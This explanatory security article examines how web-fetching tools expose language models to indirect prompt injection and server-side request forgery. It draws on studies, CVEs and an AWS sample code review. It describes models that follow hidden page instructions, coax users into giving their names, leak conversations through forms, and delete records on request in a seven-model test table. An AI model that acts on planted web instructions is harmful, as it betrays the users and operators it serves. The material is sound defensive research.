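# Risks of letting a language model fetch live web content while it answers

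## How a model fetches a web page while it answers

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting each piece from the text before it. It learns to do this from a huge body of writing that ends at some date, so it has no information about anything published later. Many developers therefore let the model request a web page, or call a web service such as a weather feed, while it answers. Such a request is a live fetch. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this feature ready-made, and a developer can also build it with a short program. Live fetching adds text written by strangers to the model's input and gives the model a way to send requests to the internet. Most of the security problems come from these two changes.

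### One question, step by step

Suppose a resident asks an assistant, "what does garden waste collection cost this year?" A council that charges for the service may well change the price every spring, so a model whose training data ends before the change has an old figure or none. AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for Amazon's own search tool, lists prices among the standard reasons for adding web access. Others include recent events, specialised questions where the model has little knowledge, and cases where the user wants a source to check.

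The application sends the question to the model along with the developer's instructions and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a set of arguments. This example has one tool, which fetches a page and takes a web address as its only argument. All of this takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once.

The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a web page itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which is structured output that names the tool and gives the address of the council's garden waste page. The address may come from the user or from earlier search results, or the model may write it itself. Where the address comes from matters a good deal for privacy.

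Software outside the model then acts on the call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a scheme in which the application runs the code and returns the result. Many developers put this code in a serverless function, a short program that a cloud provider starts when a call arrives, on servers the developer doesn't have to maintain. The program runs with a set of cloud permissions, called its execution role, and sends its request from inside the provider's data centre. It may therefore be able to reach machines that the resident's laptop cannot.

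The council's server replies with a status code, which reports success or some kind of failure, and usually with a page in HTML, the markup language of the web. HTML is full of menus, scripts and styling, so the fetch tool often reduces it to plain text. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that Anthropic runs on its own servers for its Claude models. The tool extracts text from pages and PDFs but does not support pages that JavaScript assembles in the visitor's browser. If the council's price appears only after the visitor types in a postcode, the extracted text may omit it. Plain text also loses the page's visual styling, so white lettering on a white background, which no visitor would notice, can come through as ordinary words.

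The application now sends the model a second request containing the tool definitions, the resident's question, the model's tool call and the text of the page. Anthropic estimates that an average 10-kilobyte page takes up about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and that a 500-kilobyte research paper takes up about 125,000. A few long documents can fill the context window, so a developer can set a maximum length at which the tool cuts off the page. A newer version of the tool also lets Claude write code that filters the page before its text enters the context window.

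With the page in its context window, the model either answers or writes another tool call. For example, the page might give last year's charge and link to a PDF of the new fees. The model then calls the tool again to get the PDF, and the function fetches it. Unlike the first request, this one uses an address supplied by an outsider's page. The process can repeat for as many calls as the task needs.

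### Live pages, stored copies and private files

An assistant that "searches the web" may never fetch the live page. It may instead query a search index, which stores pages that a crawler copied earlier and returns titles, snippets and sometimes whole saved pages. Amazon's tool works this way. Its setting for external web access is on by default, but AWS says that all retrieval currently comes from its own index and cache, even if a developer has granted the extra permission. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a setting with the same name, also on by default, that does allow live access. A developer who moves code from one service to the other could easily misjudge whether the assistant is reading live pages or saved copies.

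Some products mix the two. *HackedGPT* (2025), a study of ChatGPT by the security company Tenable, reports that the assistant opens pages only when the snippets in its search results aren't enough to answer the question. Even a fetched page may be a stored copy. Anthropic's fetch tool caches results to avoid repeat requests, so the text may be older than the live page. For the garden waste question, a copy saved in March could lead to a wrong answer if the price changed in April.

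A developer can instead have the model search a private collection of documents, such as the council's own fee schedules. Because staff choose what goes in, it is harder for an outsider to influence the answer, since they must first get a document into the collection. However, the answer is only as current as the last upload.

Searching a stored index does little to keep hostile text away from the model, because copying a page into the index preserves any hostile sentences in it. It does remove the request to a server the attacker chooses while the model is answering, which is an easy way to get private data out. Other ways may remain. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that the firm's engineers leaked data from AI-equipped browsers through ordinary Google searches.

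### Instructions and data in one stream

A sentence on a web page can direct a model because data and commands are mixed, a problem much older than language models. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes the solution, which was to put commands on a separate channel, a design that became standard in the 1980s. Schneier, a security technologist, groups prompt injection with this problem and with attacks in which a database or program treats data as instructions.

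David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the similarity between the two attacks can mislead. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by writing the query so that the database engine knows in advance which part is data and never executes it. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". The developer's instructions, the resident's question and the council's page form one sequence, which the model continues. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that they should concentrate on limiting the damage.

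Model developers put tags around each passage to mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to treat tool text as information and never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much of this labelling the model preserves internally. They wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tag varied, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect.

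The next test used passages from real conversations, written the way users write but tagged as tool output. The classifier put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 percent across four models and never put the probability of "tool" above 20 percent, so the style of the text outweighed its label. This also affected behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the planted command registered least as user text, and 70 percent of the time when it registered most.

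That is good evidence that the tags are a weak boundary, but models still resist many of the commands they find in web pages. Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary fake command in a web page, and all but one of the models they tested complied in 2 percent of attempts or fewer. The exception, a small open model, complied in 26 percent. They attribute this to models having learned to recognise familiar attacks without tracking where text came from. If so, attacks with unfamiliar phrasing should succeed more often, and resistance to old attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. The classifier results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the largest models track the source of text better.

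### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is the placing of instructions in outside content so that a model reading it will follow them. The attacker types nothing into the assistant and only has to write the instructions on a page that it will later read. The resident who asked about garden waste doesn't see them. For example, a page could include a line telling AI assistants to send residents to a different payment site. A page that merely states a wrong price leaves the resident just as misinformed, but it is not an injection, and defences against planted instructions will not catch it.

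The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Until then, people discussing prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, anyone who can write that text can try to steer the model. They tried such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. They also built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with tools for reading email, storing notes and requesting a web address.

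Bing Chat had a sidebar in the Edge browser that could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers hid instructions in a page's HTML comments, where a visitor would not see them, and the assistant followed them. In one session, it used small talk over several turns to get a user's name, then pressed the user to follow a link. In others, it promoted a fake gift card, refused to use *The New York Times* as a source and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Microsoft's filter blocked certain prompts when users typed them into the chat, but not when the same prompts were in a page.

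The mock applications showed what further attacks become possible when a model has more tools. One application forwarded a hostile email to the contacts in the user's address book, so the message spread like a worm. Another fetched new instructions from a simulated attacker's server before each answer. A third saved the planted instructions in its notes and followed them again in a later session. The attack on Copilot was weaker. Instructions in a code package could influence its suggestions, but the effect dropped sharply in larger projects.

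This work showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work, because Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates. To avoid harming anyone, they used local files with Bing Chat and prepared content in the mock applications, so they did not test whether a real search would lead a victim to a planted page. The models are also long out of date. Their account of the weakness still holds, though, and one of their mock tools, which requested an address and returned the response, was a fetch tool of the kind now widely used.

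### Four places where a fetch goes wrong

Trouble can enter through the text coming in, the data going out, the destination of the request, or the failure of the request.

The broadest evidence on incoming text is a survey of the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages, so the attack exists outside the laboratory. The count doesn't measure how likely a given assistant is to retrieve one of these pages, or what the model does after retrieving it. Researchers have tested each of these separately.

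Fetching a page can leak data because a web address can contain private information, which whoever runs the server can read. Claude's fetch tool leaked private details in this way, despite a rule about which addresses it could open. Submitting a form can also leak data. In May 2026, researchers at the browser company Brave asked Mozilla's Tabstack, a cloud service that browses the web for AI agents, to summarise a page they had prepared. According to Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, hidden text on the page sent the agent to a form on another site, where it entered and submitted the user's conversation. It never produced the summary. Tabstack's default settings did not check whether submitting a form was part of the task. It offered a guardrail, but developers had to switch it on. Mozilla confirmed a fix on 1 June.

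Trail of Bits breaks this kind of attack into separate movements of data. Any tool that adds outside text to the conversation can bring in instructions, and any tool that can make a web request can send out whatever the conversation contains. A fetch tool does both, so a feature that seems only to read pages can still leak data from the conversation.

The destination matters because the request starts from inside someone's cloud. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that the security engineer Jacob Krut used a ChatGPT feature to make OpenAI's servers request an access token for the company's cloud account. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker tricks a server into contacting something the attacker cannot reach directly.

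A request can also fail without an attacker being involved. The council's site may be down, or it may block automated visitors. When Anthropic's tool cannot open a page, the response still has a success status code, and the error is inside it. The model can then report the problem, try another address, or give the resident last year's price as if it had just looked it up. The evidence on which of these models do comes mostly from tests with failing tools.

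## A serverless function that lets a model read any web address

A fetch tool needs very little code. An AWS sample project on GitHub, build-on-aws/bedrock-agents-webscraper, gives a model two short Python functions to call. One opens a web address, and the other runs a Google search and opens the results. Both run on Lambda, AWS's service for serverless functions. The model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, runs in a Bedrock agent, AWS's name for a model combined with instructions and tools. Ecosyste.ms' *Setup Amazon Bedrock Agent to Webscrape & Internet Search Using Natural Language* reproduces the project's README, including the full code of both functions.

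The project is teaching code, with a README that takes newcomers through the AWS console one screen at a time and suggests asking the agent about Pikachu and LeBron James. AWS Community's *Learn Web Scraping with AWS Bedrock Agents* (2024), a walkthrough for beginners, uses it as a starter kit. The project isn't widely known. RepositoryStats' *build-on-aws / bedrock-agents-webscraper* dates the repository to February 2024 and counts 38 GitHub stars about a year later. Gaps in such code are poor evidence about how Amazon builds its own services, but they still matter because the README has readers paste the code into a real AWS account, and a developer in a hurry could easily leave the same gaps.

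AWS has closed this kind of agent to new customers as of 30 July 2026 and recommends a successor called AgentCore. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, existing agents keep working and have no planned end date. Customers who move to AgentCore can connect their existing Lambda functions to it, so the fetch code may stay in use after the original agent is gone.

### From the address to the page text

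Suppose the council built its assistant from this sample, and the resident pastes in the garden waste page's address. Reading the code, without running it, suggests the following sequence.

The model writes a tool call containing the address, and Bedrock passes it to the function in a structured message called the event. According to AWS's *Configure Lambda functions to send information that an Amazon Bedrock agent elicits*, the event also contains the user's input for that turn, a session identifier and any details the application has attached to the session. The function logs the whole event and then extracts the address.

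Before sending a request, the function checks only whether the address begins with "http://" or "https://", and adds "http://" if it doesn't. The code has no list of permitted sites, and it doesn't check whether a name leads to a private machine. The README describes the tool as a way to read a page that the user has chosen, but the function would also open an address that the model had picked up from a hostile page. Since the event includes the user's words, the code could at least check whether the address appears in them.

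The "http://" prefix does provide some protection, perhaps by accident. Python's standard web library, urllib, can open files on the machine it runs on as well as web pages, but putting the prefix in front of a local file's address turns it into a web address that leads nowhere.

The function then looks for a saved copy of the page in /tmp, a folder for temporary files. It should never find one, because it replaces the slashes in the address with underscores when it names a saved file, but searches the file names for the original address. Every request therefore goes to the live site. The function empties the folder and sends the request, identifying itself as "Mozilla/5.0", a label that browsers use.

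A website can answer a request with a redirect to a different address. urllib follows redirects automatically, and the function compares the final address with the original only after the final page has been downloaded. If the two differ, the function discards the page and reports a failure. This keeps redirected text away from the model but doesn't stop the request. If the council's address redirected to an internal server, that server would receive the request, along with any information in the address, before the comparison. The rule also blocks harmless pages, because many sites redirect visitors from "http" to "https".

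The search function uses urllib too, but it never compares the addresses. Text from wherever a redirect leads goes straight to the model.

Both functions use Beautiful Soup, a library for reading HTML, to turn the page into text. They delete the script and style elements, which contain programs and rules for the page's appearance, and keep the rest of the text. Any paragraph that the deleted rules had hidden from visitors therefore reaches the model as ordinary text. HTML comments should not reach it, because Beautiful Soup omits them when it extracts text. The comments that Greshake and colleagues used against Bing Chat would therefore fail here, but the same words in a hidden paragraph would reach the model.

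Finally, the first function cuts the text to 25,000 characters, saves it in /tmp, trims it again if the reply is too large and returns it with a success code. The model then reads the text. Its instructions tell it to act as a research analyst, prefer reliable sources such as official websites and news organisations, and try elsewhere when a site blocks it. They don't warn the model that a page might contain commands or tell it to ignore them. The results of Ye and colleagues suggest that such a warning would be a weak defence on its own.

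### What the logs keep

Both functions print far more than a working service needs. According to its code, the first function writes the page text to its log three times, once when it saves the text and twice when it prints its reply. The search function prints the full contents of every page it opens and then prints its reply. Each log also has a copy of the event, so it contains both the resident's words and the page that the assistant read.

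The README sends readers to CloudWatch, AWS's logging service, to see which addresses the search function opened. These logs are helpful for a learner, but in a public service they would give everyone with access to them a record of what residents had asked. If a resident pasted in a private link to a document, the log would contain both the link and the document. A developer could avoid most of this exposure by recording only the site's name, the status code and the size of the page.

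### What a 22 KB reply leaves out

Both functions are meant to keep their replies below 22,000 bytes. This limit is specific to the sample. AWS now lets a function return far more to a Bedrock agent, up to Lambda's limit for any direct reply. The context window doesn't require such a low limit either, since a full reply takes up only about 5,500 tokens by Anthropic's estimate.

The cap most affects the search function, which gets up to ten addresses from Google and opens them in order. Before adding each page to the reply, it checks whether the total would exceed 22 KB. If so, it adds as much of the page as will fit and stops.

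Suppose the resident searches for the garden waste charge, and the first result is a long national guide with 30 KB of text. This is over the 22 KB limit, so the function keeps the first 22 KB and stops without requesting the other nine pages. If the council's own page was second on the list, the model doesn't receive it.

Shorter pages help only a little. If the first page is 10 KB and the second is 15 KB, the function returns all of the first and 12 KB of the second, and doesn't open the other eight results. If every page has 10 KB of text, the model gets two pages and a fragment of a third. All ten pages fit only if they average about 2 KB.

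The function attaches a warning that it has cut the content, but the warning doesn't mention the unopened results, so the model could reasonably treat what it has as everything the search found. According to the README, developers can control how many addresses the search selects but have little control over which ones. Someone who wants to mislead the assistant could use a long page at the top of the results both to deliver false information and to keep out the pages that contradict it.

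The reply also leaves out where most of its text came from. The search function builds one long text in which each page follows its address, but it returns a different list, which includes addresses only for pages that the function trimmed or failed to open. The model is instructed to prefer official sources, but it may have to guess from the wording whether a page belongs to the council.

The function that opens a single address has a different problem with the cap. It measures the reply's size after converting it to JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs. If the result is, say, 3,000 bytes too large, the function deletes 3,000 characters from the end of the page. This works for English, where a letter takes up one byte, but Python's default JSON conversion writes each Cyrillic, Arabic or Chinese character as a six-byte code, so the function deletes more text than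 it needs to from pages in those scripts.

A Russian page of 10,000 characters might contain 8,500 letters and 1,500 spaces. The letters take up 51,000 bytes and the spaces 1,500, for a total of 52,500, which is 30,500 over the limit. The function then tries to delete 30,500 characters from a text that has only 10,000, so the model receives an empty page and a success code. This conclusion also comes from reading the code and has not been tested, but the arithmetic makes it very likely. A council that translated its fee page into Russian or Arabic could find that the assistant received none of the text.

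The cap limits only what the model reads. Both functions download the whole response into memory before trimming it, so a site could send a very large file and use up the function's memory or time. The README's settings allow about 4 GB of memory and one minute per call.

### Keys, roles and secrets

An attacker who controls only a page or an address is limited to what this code does with it, but one who runs their own code inside the function can do much more. They could get that code in by exploiting a flaw in one of the libraries or by tampering with a library before the developer installs it. Readers who follow the README download the libraries as a ready-made zip file, and everything in that file runs with the same permissions as the rest of the function.

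Lambda obtains access keys for those permissions from the execution role and puts them in environment variables, named values that any code in the function can read, according to AWS's *Working with Lambda environment variables*. The sample's request code can't retrieve the keys because it opens only web addresses, but an attacker's code running in the function could read them and use them to call other AWS services.

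The damage then depends on what the role permits. When a developer creates a function in the Lambda console and accepts the defaults, the role lets the function write to its log and do little else, as AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role* explains. The README's manual instructions don't add any permissions, so if a reader follows them, the function's keys should be almost useless to a thief.

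The console also lets the developer choose an existing role, which can make a harmless page reader dangerous. If the council's developer reuses the role of a program that updates residents' records, anyone who steals the function's keys can update those records too. AWS notes that developers sometimes grant a function more permissions than it needs during development, and advises them to remove the excess before release. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can draft a tighter policy from a log of what the function has done. A function that only reads public web pages needs permission to write logs and no access to other data.

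A second policy controls who can call the function. The README's example allows every Bedrock agent in the AWS account to call it, though the README recommends restricting access to one agent.

The sample has no passwords or paid-service keys to protect, because it gets its search results from Google through a free library. Developers who switch to a commercial search service will have a key to store, and AWS recommends its Secrets Manager service for this over environment variables. *Integrate dynamic web content in your generative AI application*, an AWS blog post reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes another AWS sample, an agent that searches through two outside companies, SerpAPI and Tavily. This sample keeps both keys in Secrets Manager, and the permission added to the function's role covers only those two secrets.

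The second sample is also safer because the model supplies a search query, which the code sends to one of the two search companies. A hostile page therefore can't choose the server that receives the request, though the results may still contain hostile text.

Secrets Manager does less against an attacker whose code is already running in the function, because that code can retrieve any key the function has permission to retrieve. AWS's *Use Secrets Manager secrets in Lambda functions* recommends an add-on that also caches recent secrets locally to save time. It is safer to have one function that opens arbitrary pages and has no secrets, and another that holds the search key and contacts only the search company.

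### What survives between requests

A Lambda function runs in an execution environment, a small isolated system with its own memory and /tmp folder. Starting one takes time, so Lambda may reuse an environment for many requests. Files and data in memory can last for hours, according to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*. AWS never shares an environment between customers, but the customer here is the council, so two residents who ask questions a minute apart may well use the same one.

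AWS advises developers not to keep user data in the environment, because it could leak from one request to the next. The sample saves every page there. It deletes the old page at the start of the next fetch, so usually only one is present, and because its search for saved copies fails, no resident receives a page that another requested. A developer who repaired the file names to make the cache work would remove this accidental protection. If the site showed different content to different visitors, one resident might then get a page fetched for another.

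The same process handles successive requests, so an attacker running code in the function could alter the program in memory and affect every resident whose request later reached that environment. For example, the attacker could record residents' questions or change the price in the text that the model receives.

AWS (2025) introduced a setting called tenant isolation mode to separate users in this situation. The application sends an identifier with each request, and Lambda never uses one tenant's environment for another. According to AWS's *Tenant isolation*, the developer must choose the mode when creating the function, requests without an identifier fail, and AWS charges extra for each new environment. All tenants also share the same execution role, so the mode protects leftover data but doesn't limit what stolen keys can do. Separate functions with separate roles would do both, but this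 is practical for a few departments and hardly for every resident of a town.

### Where the function can connect

By default, a Lambda function can reach the whole public internet. It runs in a network that AWS manages, with no connection to the private networks in the customer's account. This is fairly safe for a page reader, because someone who persuaded the council's assistant to request an internal database by its private address should get nothing, unless the council had also exposed the database to the internet. However, an attacker's code could send stolen data to any server on the internet.

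A developer can connect the function to a private network, which AWS calls a virtual private cloud (VPC). AWS's *Giving Lambda functions access to resources in an Amazon VPC* explains that the function can then reach only what is in that network, unless the developer also gives the network a route to the internet. A function that reads web pages needs that route, which lets it reach both public pages and internal systems. The sample's code treats their addresses alike, so an instruction on a public page could lead the model to request an internal page, and the function would return its text.

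The council could avoid this by putting the page reader in a VPC with nothing else in it. AWS security groups control which connections a resource can make, but they filter by network address and port. An assistant that should read only the council's own website would probably also need a proxy or firewall that filters by site name. A general research assistant can't be limited to a short list of sites, but its developer can still block private addresses.

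When a function joins a VPC, its execution role must give Lambda permission to create and delete network connections there, and the function's code gets the same permission. AWS supplies a rule that denies it to the code but not to Lambda. AWS also offers GuardDuty, which will not prevent a compromise but may detect one by monitoring the function's network activity for signs of an attack, such as contact with an address associated with cryptocurrency.

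Some addresses exist only inside the execution environment. AWS (2026) added one in March that returns only the Amazon data-centre zone where the function is running. Requests must include a secret token that Lambda generates for each environment. AWS's *Using the Lambda metadata endpoint* describes the token as an extra layer of protection against SSRF. The sample's code doesn't send the token, so a model tricked into requesting this address would get an error. Lambda has other local services, including the one that delivers events to the function, so a fetch tool should block all local addresses.

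## A ChatGPT feature that could be pointed at its own cloud servers

In 2025, Jacob Krut was building a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular purpose, when he obtained an access token from OpenAI's servers. The token came from a local endpoint, which on an ordinary cloud server can return credentials. Lambda's new equivalent returns only a data-centre zone.

A custom GPT can have Actions, which call outside web services. The GPT's creator supplies a schema, a machine-readable description of a service that includes the server's address and the operations the service offers. A council could describe its waste collection service this way, and ChatGPT would call it when a resident asked about bins. The calls come from OpenAI's servers, so whoever wrote a schema chose where those servers connected. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI did not properly validate the addresses.

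### Why attackers want to reach metadata services

SSRF is older than language models. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the example of a website that fetches an image from any address a visitor supplies. If the site's server is connected to the company's intranet, a visitor can supply an intranet address and read pages meant for staff. OWASP (2024), a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, points out that services that accept only local connections often have no login, so the visitor may not need a password.

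On a cloud server, the most valuable of these local services is usually the metadata service. A virtual machine, which is a rented share of a physical computer, needs its settings when it starts, and credentials for other cloud services. Cloud providers supply both through a small web service at an address that works only from inside the machine. Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* describes the version on Azure, the cloud that OpenAI was using. The service runs over unencrypted HTTP, and any program on the machine can query it without a password. It also issues access tokens for the machine's managed identity, an account that belongs to the machine. Whoever holds a token can act as that machine until the token expires.

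Microsoft tells customers not to use the service as a channel for sensitive data, even though it issues tokens. Elsewhere, Microsoft admits that handing out secrets this way is inherently risky, and estimates that such weaknesses have affected hundreds of companies and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in losses.

As a safeguard, Azure's service rejects any request that lacks a particular header, a labelled line sent with the request. Microsoft's public documentation describes the header, but the check still works because someone who controls only the address of a request usually can't add a header to it. Datadog Security Labs gives the same reason for a similar requirement on AWS.

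### Three checks that failed

Two of OpenAI's published rules should have kept Actions away from the metadata service. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* requires every Action to use https, the encrypted form of HTTP, with a valid public certificate. The metadata service doesn't support https, so a schema that named it directly would have broken the rule. Krut's schema passed because it named an ordinary https server instead.

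That server replied with a redirect to the metadata service. OpenAI's software followed it from https to http, and from the public internet to an address inside its own machine, without applying the https rule again. It then returned the metadata service's reply to the conversation, whereas the AWS sample's page reader would have sent the same request but discarded the reply.

The request still needed Microsoft's header, and according to OpenAI's notes, Actions do not support custom headers. But the authentication settings let a creator name the header that carried the key, because web services expect their keys in differently named headers. Krut used this setting to supply the header that Azure required. The metadata service would have refused the request if the software had dropped the key when the redirect led to a different site.

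The https and header rules were indirect protections that would not have mattered if the software had checked the final destination and refused to connect to an address inside its own machine. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* still lists the custom header option, so the fix presumably blocks the destination, the redirect or that particular header.

OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and patched it quickly. It is unclear how much damage the token could have done. SecurityWeek reports that it could have given Krut access to the Azure infrastructure that OpenAI used, but doesn't report that Krut accessed anything with it. The token's reach depended on the permissions of the machine's identity, just as a stolen Lambda key's reach depends on the function's execution role. The finding is good evidence that a custom GPT's creator could obtain an OpenAI credential, but not that the credential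 gave access to customers' conversations.

ChatGPT can ask users to approve an Action before it runs. This protects users from a custom GPT's creator, but it would not have stopped Krut, who was both user and creator. OpenAI plans to retire most custom GPTs on 11 December 2026, and later in some workspaces, but other products have copied the feature.

### LibreChat

LibreChat is an open-source chat application that organisations can run on their own servers. Its own version of Actions had weaker protection than OpenAI's. A logged-in user could write a schema that made the model call addresses that only the LibreChat server could reach, including cloud metadata services. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, published the record of this flaw, CVE-2025-66201, on 29 November 2025. The developers fixed it in version 0.8.1-rc2.

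Lisa Gnedt and Michael Koppmann of the Vienna research centre SBA Research found another flaw, CVE-2025-69222, in the same version. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, LibreChat's default settings did not restrict which services an agent could call. An agent could therefore call the RAG API, an internal service in the standard installation that helps the model search documents. An attacker only had to supply an internal address and, unlike Krut, did not have to get past several rules. If a council ran LibreChat for its staff, an employee might have been able to reach colleagues' documents this way.

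The two flaws are rated 8.1 and 9.1 out of 10 for severity on the same version of the scale, but the difference is mostly a matter of judgement. SBA Research counted harm to systems beyond LibreChat, which the official score for the earlier flaw doesn't include.

NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, mistakenly lists 0.8.1-rc2 as both the vulnerable version and the fixed one. An administrator who relied on that entry would have kept the flaw. SBA Research's *LibreChat Server-Side Request Forgery (CVE-2025-69222)* gives the fixed version as 0.8.2-rc2, which matches the release notes that NVD links to. It also advises administrators to set a list of allowed domains and specify the protocol and port for each. Otherwise, permission to call a public website could also cover an administrative service on the same server.

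### The "ChatGPT flaw" in another project

People often cite a third flaw, CVE-2024-27564, as evidence that attackers have exploited ChatGPT through SSRF. In March 2025, the security company Veriti counted 10,479 attempts to exploit it in one week, all from a single IP address. Social media posts collected in Intruder's *CVE-2024-27564* describe this as an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT.

The flaw is in "chatgpt", an open-source project by the developer dirk1983 that is unrelated to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The official description of the flaw, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024), calls the repository's name misleading. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) also makes clear that OpenAI's product is a separate platform.

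The vulnerable file, pictureproxy.php, takes an address directly from the web request, much like the image fetcher in MDN's example, so an attacker can exploit it without manipulating a language model. The 10,479 attempts show that attackers look for SSRF in software associated with AI, but they don't show how many succeeded or provide any evidence about OpenAI's servers.

### Checking where a request really goes

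Comparing the address with a list of forbidden names is not a sufficient defence, as LibreChat's next flaws show. After SBA Research's report, the developers added a check on the host name, the part of a web address that identifies the server. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-31945*, they didn't check which numeric address the name led to. Computers look this up in the domain name system (DNS), where the owner of a domain controls the answer. An attacker can therefore register a harmless-looking name and point it at a private address. LibreChat's developers fixed this in version 0.8.3-rc1.

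Checking the number is also difficult, because the same address can be written in several ways. OSV's *CVE-2026-31943* (2026) records that LibreChat's function for recognising private addresses missed some of them when an older-style address was embedded in the newer, longer format. Any logged-in user could get past the check. dipsylala's *CWE-918*, a guide for programmers, recommends using the same code to interpret an address during the check and during the request, so that both use the same destination.

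A correct check can also go out of date within a second. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker's domain points to a public IP address when the software checks it and a private one when the software connects. *SSRF defense in depth*, a blog post by the security vendor Unveiltech, recommends looking up the domain once and connecting to the address that passed the check. This makes https harder to handle, because a site's certificate normally covers its name, so the software has to check the certificate against the name even though it connects to the address.

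Each redirect needs the same checks as the original address, because it is a new address from an outsider. Cornucopia's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* reproduces OWASP's advice to turn redirects off, which is sensible for a tool that calls one known service. A general page reader needs redirects to reach many ordinary sites, so it should follow them one at a time and run the full check before each new request.

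The check works best in the code that opens the connection, because that code has the actual IP address and runs again after every redirect. OWASP prefers a short list of permitted destinations, where practical, to a list of forbidden ones.

### Filtering outside the application

Developers can still forget to apply a check. In June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-54033* (2026) recorded another LibreChat flaw, in which users could set the base address for certain requests and the software did not validate it. By then LibreChat's developers had known about SSRF for at least seven months and had fixed it several times elsewhere in the code.

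A filtering proxy guards against this kind of oversight. It is a separate program that makes web requests for the application and refuses forbidden destinations. The network must also block the application from connecting in any other way, or the forgotten code will bypass the proxy. With both in place, a new feature with no checks of its own can't reach the company's internal network.

A firewall elsewhere on the network can't block requests to the metadata service, because that traffic never leaves the physical host. Microsoft also tells programs to bypass proxies when they query the service. An administrator therefore has to block the fetch tool's access to it with a firewall rule on the machine itself. The proxy's machine needs protection too, since a proxy that accepted a request for metadata could return its own token.

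Cloud providers have also made metadata services harder to abuse. AWS designed the second version of its service partly to protect against SSRF flaws that developers haven't patched. A program must first get a temporary token through a type of request that ordinary page fetches don't use, then send that token in a header. A simple page reader can't do either step. The protection is weaker for LibreChat's Actions because they let users choose both the request type and the headers.

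Microsoft released a stronger system for Azure in the same month as Krut's disclosure. Shaik (2025) explains in *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* that an agent on the virtual machine identifies the program making each request and signs the request if that program has permission. The metadata service rejects unsigned requests.

Turning this on may not be enough to stop an attack like Krut's. By default, Microsoft keeps the existing rule that every user on the machine may query the metadata service, so the agent would also sign a request that an attacker triggers through the fetch tool. The owner has to write a narrower access list that excludes the tool. This works only if the tool has no legitimate need for metadata, which is a good reason to run it as a separate program, preferably on a machine whose identity has no permissions.

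### When the model chooses the address

In the ChatGPT and LibreChat cases, a person with an account wrote the address into a schema, and the model only triggered the call. A fetch tool that accepts any address exposes the server to many more people. An attacker without an account can put an address on a web page, and the model may fetch it after reading the page. The logs will then show the request in an innocent user's session.

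Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested how readily models make such requests. They built a concert-ticket assistant with a tool that could fetch any address. On the same server, they put an administrative service that required no login but accepted requests only from that machine. They then tried to make seven models call this service, either by typing instructions into the chat or by planting them in a concert review that the assistant would read for another user.

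Each figure below is the number of successes in ten attempts. In the "silent change" attack, the service carried out a command but returned an empty reply. The last two columns cover the planted review, first without and then with a list of permitted addresses in the model's instructions.

| Model | Test for a service | Read user records | Delete a record | Silent change | Review, no list | Review, with list |
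|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt, so the choice of model clearly matters. But a model's resistance to one request is weak evidence that it will resist another. Gemini never tested for a service on the attacker's behalf, yet it deleted a record every time.

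The list of permitted addresses stopped all the attacks typed into the chat, but with Llama it failed completely against the planted review. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had also changed the review, adding a false claim that the list now included the internal address, so the result doesn't show that the list made Llama more vulnerable. The model received the list only as more text. A list in the fetch tool's code would have blocked the request whatever the review contained.

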